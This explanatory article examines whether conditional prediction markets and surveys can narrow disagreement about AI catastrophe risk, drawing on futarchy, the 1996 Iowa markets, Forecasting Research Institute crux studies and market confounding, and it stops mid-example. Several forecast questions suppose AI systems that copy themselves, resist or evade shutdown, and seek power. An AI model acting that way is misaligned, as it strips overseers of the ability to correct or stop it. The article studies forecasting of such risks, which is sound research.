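# Can conditional forecasting markets help settle disputes about AI risk?

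## How a conditional market works and what the AI risk dispute is about

A conditional market is a betting market on whether some event Y will happen if another event X does. If X does not happen, the organizer cancels every bet and returns the money. Economists have discussed such markets since the 1990s, mainly as a way to advise governments and companies on their choices. People disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for humanity this century and which measures would lower that risk, and argument has barely narrowed the dispute. Some forecasters now hope that conditional markets, or surveys with questions of the same form, can help.

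### From a plain bet to a conditional one

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance values it at 40 cents and expects to profit by buying, while one who thinks the chance is 20% expects to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so observers read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. This reading is approximate because it ignores fees and the possibility that a dollar may be worth more to a trader in some futures than in others.

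A conditional market adds a third possible ending. Suppose a trader pays $0.30 for one contract on Y, conditional on X:

| What happens | The buyer receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | $1.00 | +$0.70 |
| X without Y | nothing | −$0.30 |
| no X | $0.30 (stake refunded) | $0 |

In the last case the organizer voids the market, and every trader gets the stake back. That row adds nothing to anyone's gains or losses, so only the first two matter for the price. At a price p the buyer expects to gain P(X and Y) × (1 − p) and to lose P(X without Y) × p. The two balance when

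p = P(X and Y) / P(X),

which is the textbook definition of P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X. A trader can therefore think X unlikely and still have a view on the right price. What suffers is the reward. Someone who gives X a probability of 5% expects to get the stake back nineteen times in twenty, with nothing to show for the effort.

Refunds also cause a bookkeeping problem. Bolton Bailey (2025) gives an example in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*. A trader buys 100 contracts at €0.50, sells them at €0.75 and withdraws the money, including €25 of profit. If X then does not happen, the exchange must reverse both trades, but the trader has already withdrawn the profit. To avoid this, the exchange has to hold winnings until the condition resolves, which gives people less reason to trade.

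A design without refunds is as old as the idea itself. Robin Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, a short essay that the economist posted on the web in April 1996, proposed four assets, each of which pays $1 in exactly one combination of two events. Hanson's events were the re-election of Bill Clinton as US president and a war during the next presidential term. With invented prices, the market might look like this:

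| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton wins | $0.06 | $0.54 |
| Clinton loses | $0.06 | $0.34 |

The four prices add up to $1 because exactly one of the assets will pay out. The prices in the top row imply a 60% chance of a Clinton victory and a 6% chance of a victory followed by war. The probability of war given a Clinton victory is therefore 0.06 / 0.60 = 10%. Given a Clinton defeat, it is 0.06 / 0.40 = 15%, although the two war assets cost the same.

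Bailey points out that a trader can build the refundable bet from these assets. A trader with $10 buys ten of each asset in the bottom row for $4, then spends the other $6 on a hundred of the assets that pay if Clinton wins and there is a war. If Clinton loses, the trader gets the $10 back. If Clinton wins, the trader gets $100 if there is a war and nothing otherwise. A hundred conditional contracts at 10 cents each would give the same result, but the exchange would have to reverse those trades if Clinton lost.

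### Markets that inform and markets that help choose

In many conditional markets, the people who watch the price don't control the condition. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, imagine a market on the price of oil if war breaks out in the Middle East. A household might use it to decide when to buy heating oil or replace a furnace, but has no say over whether war breaks out.

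In a decision market, by contrast, the conditions are options open to a decision-maker. Each option has its own conditional market, and the prices inform the decision or, in the strong version, determine it. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson lists possible examples: war deaths if the United States moves troops, a company's stock price if the board dismisses the chief executive, and unemployment if the central bank raises interest rates. The user compares prices across the options. This comparison shows how the outcome correlates with the choice, which may differ from the choice's effect on the outcome.

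The idea is mainly the work of the economist Hanson. *My Best Idea* (2026) describes it as a combination of two older ideas: speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information, and information is valuable mainly for the decisions it informs. A 1999 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* set out the proposal under the name "decision markets", and Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* soon coining the name "futarchy" for its use in government. Hanson's manifesto, *Futarchy*, proposes leaving goals to democracy and means to betting. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, something like gross domestic product with health, leisure and the environment added. Traders would then bet on that measure under two conditions, that a proposed policy passes and that it does not. If the price were clearly higher on the condition that the policy passes, the proposal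 would become law.

No country has tried this. Hanson says that for a long time it was hard to find organizations willing to test even the modest, advisory version, because their decision-making is usually political. He says some trials have begun, but only in the last few years.

### The Iowa markets of 1996

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange that the University of Iowa has run since 1988 with a cap of $500 on each trader's investment, opened an early conditional market on 4 February 1996. Hanson's essay, which appeared nearly twelve weeks later, complained that the exchange let people bet on who would win the presidency but not on what would happen then. The conditional market covered a narrower question, which was how each leading Republican contender would do against Clinton if nominated. The exchange listed two contracts for each contender. If the party nominated that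 person, one contract paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share.

Once the party had settled on Bob Dole, the contracts for every other possible nominee became worthless, with no refunds. Each price therefore reflected both the chance of nomination and the vote that would follow, and Berg and Rietz separated the two by division. For example, if we invent prices of $0.38 for the contract on Dole's vote share and $0.42 for the one on Clinton's share against Dole, the pair costs $0.80. The two vote shares must add up to 100%, so the pair pays exactly $1 if the party nominates Dole, and its price of $0.80 is the probability of that nomination. Dole's expected share of the vote if nominated is 0.38 / 0.80 = 47.5%, and Clinton's is 52.5%.

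Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts in the 39 days before the nomination was effectively decided. On every day but one, the prices implied that Dole would lose to Clinton, on average by 5.18 percentage points. Clinton won in November by 9.2 points. Throughout the period, at least one other candidate looked stronger than Dole, and the average forecast for the others was a Republican win by 0.86 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that Republicans could have used the prices to see that they were nominating a weak candidate and to find a better one.

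The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The Dole forecast had the right winner and missed each side's share of the vote by about two points. The forecasts for the other candidates could not be tested, because the party nominated none of them. They were also fragile, because they came from dividing very small prices. Dole's chance of nomination had passed 90% by the time the former governor Lamar Alexander withdrew on 6 March, so all the remaining pairs together cost less than ten cents. If both contracts in a pair cost two cents, the implied vote is even, but if one of them rises to three cents, it becomes 60 to 40. Berg and Rietz acknowledge this instability in a note.

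Berg and Rietz also tried to infer a conditional forecast where no conditional contract existed. Many people had expected General Colin Powell to run, but he ruled it out on 8 November 1995, and Clinton's price in the ordinary market on the presidency jumped the same day. Over 137 days around that date, each one-point rise in the chance of Powell's name going before the convention went with a fall of about 0.04 points in Clinton's chance of winning. Berg and Rietz take this as a sign that Powell would have been a strong opponent. But if their equation is extended to the case where Powell is certain to run, Clinton's chance drops only from about 45% to 41%, and a correlation between two prices is weaker evidence than the price of a conditional contract.

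### The two camps

The dispute over AI risk has two loose camps. The concerned camp puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at many per cent, and the skeptical camp puts it near or below one per cent. AI safety researchers are prominent in the concerned camp. The skeptical camp includes many superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and a good number of academic and industry researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a small 2023 exercise in which the median concerned participant ended at 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic at 0.12%. Participants gave these estimates in a survey and staked no money on them. Individual views vary even more widely. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)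 cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief that roughly match the camps. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Asked on a five-point scale whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, so the figures indicate a pattern but do not measure the size of each camp.

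Profession also doesn't reliably predict which side someone is on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which AI experts gave an average probability of 11% that AI's impact will rank with the rise of humans by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. The two groups' answers were even closer for the levels of impact just below that. The question covers the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, but the similar answers show that "experts against superforecasters" is a poor name for the present dispute.

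The camps disagree about factual questions, such as whether AI systems will resist being switched off, and about policy questions, such as whether a licensing law or a treaty would help. People can easily agree on one kind of question and disagree on the other. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may disagree about whether a treaty would lower it. Two others may agree that the treaty would halve the risk but disagree about whether to sign it, because one thinks it would cut the risk from 20% to 10% and the other from 0.12% to 0.06%.

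Betting can settle a disagreement only if an observable outcome could settle it, and much of the dispute about AI risk seems to be of that kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of three debates about AI, finds that the speakers on existential risk disagree about where the technology is heading and what it will cause, but hardly disagree about which consequences are desirable. For example, they disagree about whether the usual pattern, in which societies develop countermeasures to a new danger, applies to a failure from which nobody recovers. In a debate about AI companions, by contrast, the speakers also disagree about what a good human connection is, which no market could settle.

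### The hope and the suspicion

On the factual side, conditional forecasts are meant to tie the distant catastrophe to nearer events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one such series, *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its ultimate question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Participants forecast this question and four nearer indicators. For each indicator, they then forecast the ultimate question again, once assuming the indicator comes true and once assuming it does not. They submit probabilities and do not trade. If the forecasts are good, they show which news should change people's minds about the risk, years before anyone learns the final answer.

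A conditional market can also use a policy choice as its condition instead of an indicator. Two markets on the chance of catastrophe, one if governments adopt a treaty and one if they do not, would together form a decision market in Hanson's sense. Surveys already collect similar conditional probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. People who favor slowing AI down will read these numbers as estimates of a policy's effect, although slow progress is not itself a policy.

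The rival suspicion is that such numbers, with or without money behind them, only repeat what the participants already believed. If concerned traders would pay 20 cents for a contract and skeptics would pay a tenth of a cent, the price will fall somewhere between, depending on who trades and how much they can spend. Hanson's answer in 1996 was "Put up or shut up", since anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by correcting it. Hanson's manifesto adds that people who overrate their knowledge eventually lose their money and fall silent. It cites a respectable record: betting odds beat the predictions of racetrack experts, orange juice futures beat government weather forecasts, and an internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. In each case, the result came soon enough for the traders who were wrong to lose money and for the others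 to see it. A contract on human extinction by 2100 gives today's traders very little of that feedback.

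## What makes a question a crux, and what the camps' cruxes turned out to be

Here, a nearer-term question is a crux for someone if its answer would change their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Almost any question about AI would meet that definition, so the Forecasting Research Institute ranks questions by two measures. The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their own belief. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two forecasters' beliefs.

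### How much one person expects to learn

An alarming event makes a poor crux if nobody expects it. Someone might become far more worried if an AI system killed thousands of people by 2030. But if they give this a chance of one in a thousand, they expect to reach 2030 with their opinion almost unchanged. The value of information (VOI) therefore weights each possible change of mind by the probability of the answer that would cause it:

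VOI = P(C) × K[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U|not C), P(U)]

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far a new probability p lies from an old one q:

K[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. VOI is how much they expect learning the answer to C to improve their score on U.

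The most informative possible question is U itself, so it sets each forecaster's maximum VOI. With logarithms to base 10, that maximum is about 0.24 for a person who gives U a probability of 25%. For a person at 0.1% it is about 0.0034, because someone that sure expects to learn little even from being told the answer. To compare the camps, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also report each VOI as a percentage of the forecaster's own maximum. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Yet K is nearly nine times larger for the second move, and the first is larger only as a share of the maximum.

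In an invented example that illustrates both measures, C is the event that testers find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 40% | 10% | |
| Probability of U now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| Probability of U if C happens | 32% | 1% | 31 points |
| Probability of U if C does not happen | 12% | 0.022% | 12 points |

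The concerned forecaster's VOI for C is 0.013, about 6% of the maximum. The skeptic's is 0.0008, but that is 19% of a much smaller maximum. Both would count C as a strong crux.

### Why each side expects the other to move

The value of discrimination (VOD) needs a distance between two people's probabilities, a and b. The institute adds the two divergences, D = K[a, b] + K[b, a], which is what each person would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's view if the other were right. Then

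VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D if C + P\*(not C) × D if not C]

P\* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, meaning that its answer should bring the two closer together, and a question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. In the example, odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 9 give a compromise of 21%, and the VOD is 19% of the present disagreement.

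The compromise hides the odd fact that the gap, in percentage points, grows if C happens. It goes from 19.9 points to 31, because the concerned forecaster's estimate rises by 12 points and the skeptic's by less than one. If C does not happen, the gap shrinks to 12. The expected gap is 0.4 × 31 + 0.6 × 12 = 19.6 points by the concerned forecaster's odds, almost what it is today, and 0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.9 points by the skeptic's.

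The two answers differ because forecasters can't expect their own estimates to change on average. If the concerned forecaster expected to end up at 15%, the forecast should already be 15%. Instead, the concerned forecaster's possible updates average out to the current 20% (0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 12 = 20). Any narrowing that one forecaster expects must therefore come from the other. By the concerned forecaster's odds, the skeptic's estimate would rise on average from 0.12% to 0.41%. By the skeptic's odds, the concerned forecaster's estimate would fall on average from 20% to 14%. The skeptic expects more narrowing because the concerned forecaster's estimate has further to fall.

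In general, the change one person expects in the other's estimate of U is the difference between their probabilities for C, multiplied by how much the other's estimate depends on C. So two people who agree on how likely C is don't expect the gap between their estimates of U to narrow in percentage points, however much each could learn from C.

An ordinary market on the crux can therefore narrow the disagreement. Suppose both forecasters trust a price of 25 cents for C and adopt it as their probability, while keeping their views of what C would mean. The concerned forecaster falls to 17%, the skeptic rises to 0.27%, and the gap narrows to 16.7 points before C is resolved. The rest of the gap comes from their conditional probabilities, so no price on C alone can close it.

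### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the exercise that produced the two camps' median estimates, looking for cruxes between people who actually disagreed about AI risk. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the two sides had also failed to persuade each other. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute paid participants by the hour for their forecasts.

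Participants began by forecasting the probability of U, which covered extinction and any collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. They then argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median concerned participant moved from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the most worried skeptic forecast 2% and the least worried concerned participant 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

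The debate explained little of even this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

Misunderstanding explains little of the failure to converge. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. That argument reverses the burden of proof, since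 the skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

### What each camp would watch for

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast, and developed four meant to take about an hour each. Nearly all the questions were due to resolve by 2030. The table shows the value of information of eight questions for the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum.

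| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
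| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction will almost surely exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| An AI system, acting on its own, sways a democratic election | 0.09% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's cruxes tend to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would not have changed the skeptics' estimate. The skeptics' cruxes tend to be about lethal technology and visible misbehavior by AI, which fits their arguments that killing everyone is hard and that theories without examples deserve little weight.

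Six questions, some on popular topics of public debate, were useless as cruxes because they had no value of information for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth will average 4% a year to 2030, whether the US government will require tests before AI systems are released, and whether AI will become a partisan issue. The questions failed partly because of their wording. Many participants did not see 4% growth as surprising or as clearly connected with AI.

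Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the top crux in both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow the crowd. That is a sensible way to learn but an odd crux, because it identifies whom a forecaster trusts without identifying the evidence that would persuade those people. If every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to change their mind, none of them will. It also gives the other camp no reason to change its view. One skeptic said that if the alignment researchers' reasoning was unconvincing now, a later change of mind on their part need not matter either.

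Group medians understate what some individuals expected to learn. If each participant could learn the answer to the question that scored highest for them, the median gain would be 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among skeptics. These figures are somewhat too high, because anyone who answers three dozen questions, most of them in ten minutes, will make some mistakes, and picking each person's highest score tends to select the mistakes that raise it.

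### A twentieth of the gap

With 11 people on each side, there were 121 pairs of opponents. The question about replication and shutdown, to be judged by the testing organization METR (then ARC Evals) or a similar group, was the best convergent crux for 33 pairs, more than any other question. Its ten-minute version was the best for another 16. The study illustrates this crux with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

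| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of U now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability of U if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability of U if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

On the logarithmic measure, the answer would remove 5.35% of this pair's disagreement. The report's abstract gives the reduction as about one point out of roughly 20, while its summary gives 1.2 points out of 22.7. The starting gap of 22.7 is correct for this pair, but the fall of 1.2 seems to come from applying the logarithmic percentage to a gap in plain points. Weighting the two possible gaps by the compromise probability of 22% gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one.

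Blake and Yael show the same pattern as the invented example. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points by Yael's odds and falls to 20.9 by Blake's. Most of the convergence would come from concerned forecasters worrying a little less after an uneventful 2030. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group disagreed about whether the finding should raise or lower their estimates. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than expected, while others would be reassured that tests were good enough to catch it.

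The crux expected to widen the disagreement most was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast was one in a billion, would not move either way. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. Using Riley's probability, the expected gap between their forecasts would stay at 30 points. Using a compromise of about 5%, it would grow to about 33 points, because Riley would be much more likely to end up more worried.

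All these calculations depend on people's predictions of how their own opinions would change, and those predictions may be poor. The study used both a ten-minute and an hour-long version of a question about whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the short version, the median concerned participant expected to raise their estimate to 37% if this happened. In the long version, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, even though several were lowering theirs because of policy news.

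Opponents may also picture different events when they read the same words, a problem that the researcher Alex Lawsen suggested to Rosenberg and colleagues. Asked to suppose that an AI system resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying governments, while a skeptic may imagine a minor lab result that only technically meets the criteria. They then seem to disagree about what the evidence means, although both might react the same way to the same event. A betting market would need more precise wording because money depends on it, but wording cannot remove the problem entirely.

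### Better questions from interviews

A small effect could mean that the participants missed the best questions. The Metaculus series on AI extinction came from an attempt to find better ones. For the study *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked them to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. The institute's staff then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interview notes.

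Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and on Manifold, another forecasting platform. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response will fail to reduce the danger. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

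The comparison favors the interview questions for two reasons. Nobody wrote the platform questions to be informative about extinction. Also, many of the interview questions reached the final survey because they had done well in the quick round, which used the same eight raters, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity.

The averages also depend heavily on individual raters. The top question for 2030, about AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from voting, banking, travel or the internet, averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, mostly because of one rater. This rater gave the scenario a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it came true, which yields 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged about half a percent. No difference between the average scores of individual questions was statistically significant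 in the main survey, so the study provides stronger evidence that interviews can produce more informative questions than it does for any ranking of those questions.

The new questions did not bridge the camps either. Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions as the superforecasters, and their highest-scoring question was whether the world will still lack a well-aligned, broadly capable AI system in 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters. This split resembles the one in the adversarial collaboration but does not independently confirm it, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both projects.

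*Conditional Trees* tested what several surprises together would do, which the adversarial collaboration had not. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes for four leading questions. If all four went badly, their average estimate would rise almost elevenfold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall by about two thirds. A run of bad news could move the skeptics a long way toward the concerned camp, even though no single item would. But one forecaster, who had moved from 1% to 4.2% since the earlier survey, accounts for well over half of the 0.94% average.

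### When powerful AI arrives and what it does

The camps disagree less when the question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The medians were as follows.

| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptical |
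|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. The two groups' medians in the last row are similar, but their answers differ more than the medians suggest. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes, which was higher than the answers of three quarters of the concerned group. Two people can also give similar totals when one fears extinction and the other fears a miserable but populated world.

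The camps mostly agree about when powerful AI will arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagree about what follows. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a 20% chance (against 4% in the concerned group) that society will develop powerful AI and then not deploy it widely.

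Economists show a similar pattern on a different subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, then forecast the US economy under each. These are conditional forecasts, but they come from a survey rather than a market. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

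The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that AI progress will be moderate or rapid rather than slow. Even so, the median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of about 2.5%, only modestly above official projections. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% by 2050. They also expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. These changes would be large, but each has a precedent in American history. The economists also disagreed far more about the rapid scenario than about the economy overall.

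A forecaster's overall expectation is the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each scenario. Two experts can therefore disagree because they give rapid progress different probabilities or because they expect it to have different effects. To see which matters more, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of answers among its sources. Experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. This contradicts the view, which Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham (2025), that the pace of progress is the main source of disagreement.

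Two hypothetical economists both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it. With it, one expects 3% and the other 7%, so their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 4.5%. A market on whether progress will be rapid would not help explain their disagreement, since they already agree on the odds. If rapid progress then arrives, the gap between their forecasts doubles from two points to four, because they agreed only about growth without it. Only the growth figures of the following years can show which of them was right.

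A finding about growth need not hold for catastrophe, but several capability questions in the adversarial collaboration showed the same pattern. Skeptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and the concerned group gave 65%. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether this happened or not, and learning the answer was likely to widen the median pair's disagreement by 1%. Learning whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car would have narrowed it by 2.8%. The clearest case was the question of whether global growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, yet across both groups ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would be neither. Some thought it would prove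 that people can control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI is near.

A market on when AI will pass some test can therefore be accurate, heavily traded and useful for planning, yet leave most of the dispute about risk unresolved. To address the rest, organizers would have to make the milestone the condition and let people trade on what happens afterward. For example, if testers find that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown, will a developer lose control of one within the next three years? Concerned and skeptical traders could agree on how likely the finding is and still have reason to bet against each other on what follows.

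## Why the probability given a policy is not the effect of the policy

The price of a conditional contract estimates P(Y|X), whether X is a discovery, such as a test result, or a decision, such as signing a treaty. Someone deciding whether to do X instead needs the probability of Y if they intervene to bring X about and leave everything before it unchanged, which statisticians write as P(Y|do(X)). The two probabilities differ when something else influences both X and Y.

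### An election and a treaty

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, shows the difference with an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters want to know whether their choice affects the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack, so they set up a market. The example has seven equally likely futures.

| Future | Kim Jong-un | Winner | Nuclear attack |
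|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in power | Clinton | yes |
| 2 | in power | Clinton | no |
| 3 | in power | Bush | yes |
| 4 | in power | Bush | no |
| 5 | overthrown | Clinton | no |
| 6 | overthrown | Bush | no |
| 7 | overthrown | Bush | no |

By assumption, switching the winner would not change the last column in any row. The chance of an attack is therefore two in seven, whoever the voters choose. But an attack happens in one of the three futures where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. The market would show a risk of 33% with Clinton and 25% with Bush, even if every trader knew that the election made no difference. Voters who followed the prices would choose Bush, which would not lower the risk. Kim's survival is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the condition (who wins) and the outcome (whether there is an attack).

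Several readers found the example contrived, and one asked when people would learn Kim's fate. If they learned it before trading ended, the prices would correctly show the same risk for both candidates, which would be one in two if Kim was in power and zero if he was gone. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the news comes after people trade but early enough to affect the decision.

A treaty to pause AI development could easily follow that timeline, because governments might sign it only once the danger was clear. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and the treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in each.

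| | Danger becomes plain | Danger does not become plain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 20 | 80 |
| Futures in which governments sign | 15 | 5 |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 40% | 4% |

The treaty halves the risk of catastrophe, from 11.2% if governments never signed to 5.6% if they signed in every future. Governments sign in 20 futures, and on average 3.1 of these end in catastrophe, so the contract conditional on a treaty is worth 15.5 cents. Of the 80 futures without a treaty, 5 end in catastrophe, so the other contract is worth about 6 cents. Anyone comparing the two prices would wrongly conclude that the treaty more than doubles the risk.

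Both prices are still correct as conditional probabilities. Before any news, the overall risk is 8.1%. A forecaster who hears that governments have signed should raise that to 15.5%, because the signature is mostly a sign that the danger has become plain. This is the right quantity for a crux. One of the concerned group's best cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That question is useful purely as evidence, since lowering the estimates would not itself make AI safer. In a dispute over whether to sign the treaty, however, people need to compare 5.6% with 11.2%, and they can't work out either figure from the two prices.

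People who use these markets can't correct for the bias by always assuming that a policy is better than its price suggests. If governments sign treaties mainly when they already trust each other and regulate AI well, the risk given a treaty will look low even if the treaty does nothing.

It can be hard to tell from an actual market's prices whether a policy would cause an outcome or only reveal that the outcome was already more likely. In 2022, traders on a play-money site put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related prices implied 5.4% if it did not. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), thought the gap was probably there because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But the same prices could also fit if the declaration revealed that NATO's leaders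 were more aggressive than people had realized, and so more likely to send tanks as well.

### The coin test

In that case the hidden fact was the temperament of the people in charge. Anders_H thought the market would give the right answer if a government committed in advance to choosing solely by the closing prices, so that those people had no say. In June 2025 Dynomight published a thought experiment meant to show that this does not work, and Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market on Manifold.

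Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organizer reveals which side it is 24 hours before trading closes. At the close, the organizer flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price, pays $1 on each of those contracts if the coin lands heads, and voids the market on the other coin.

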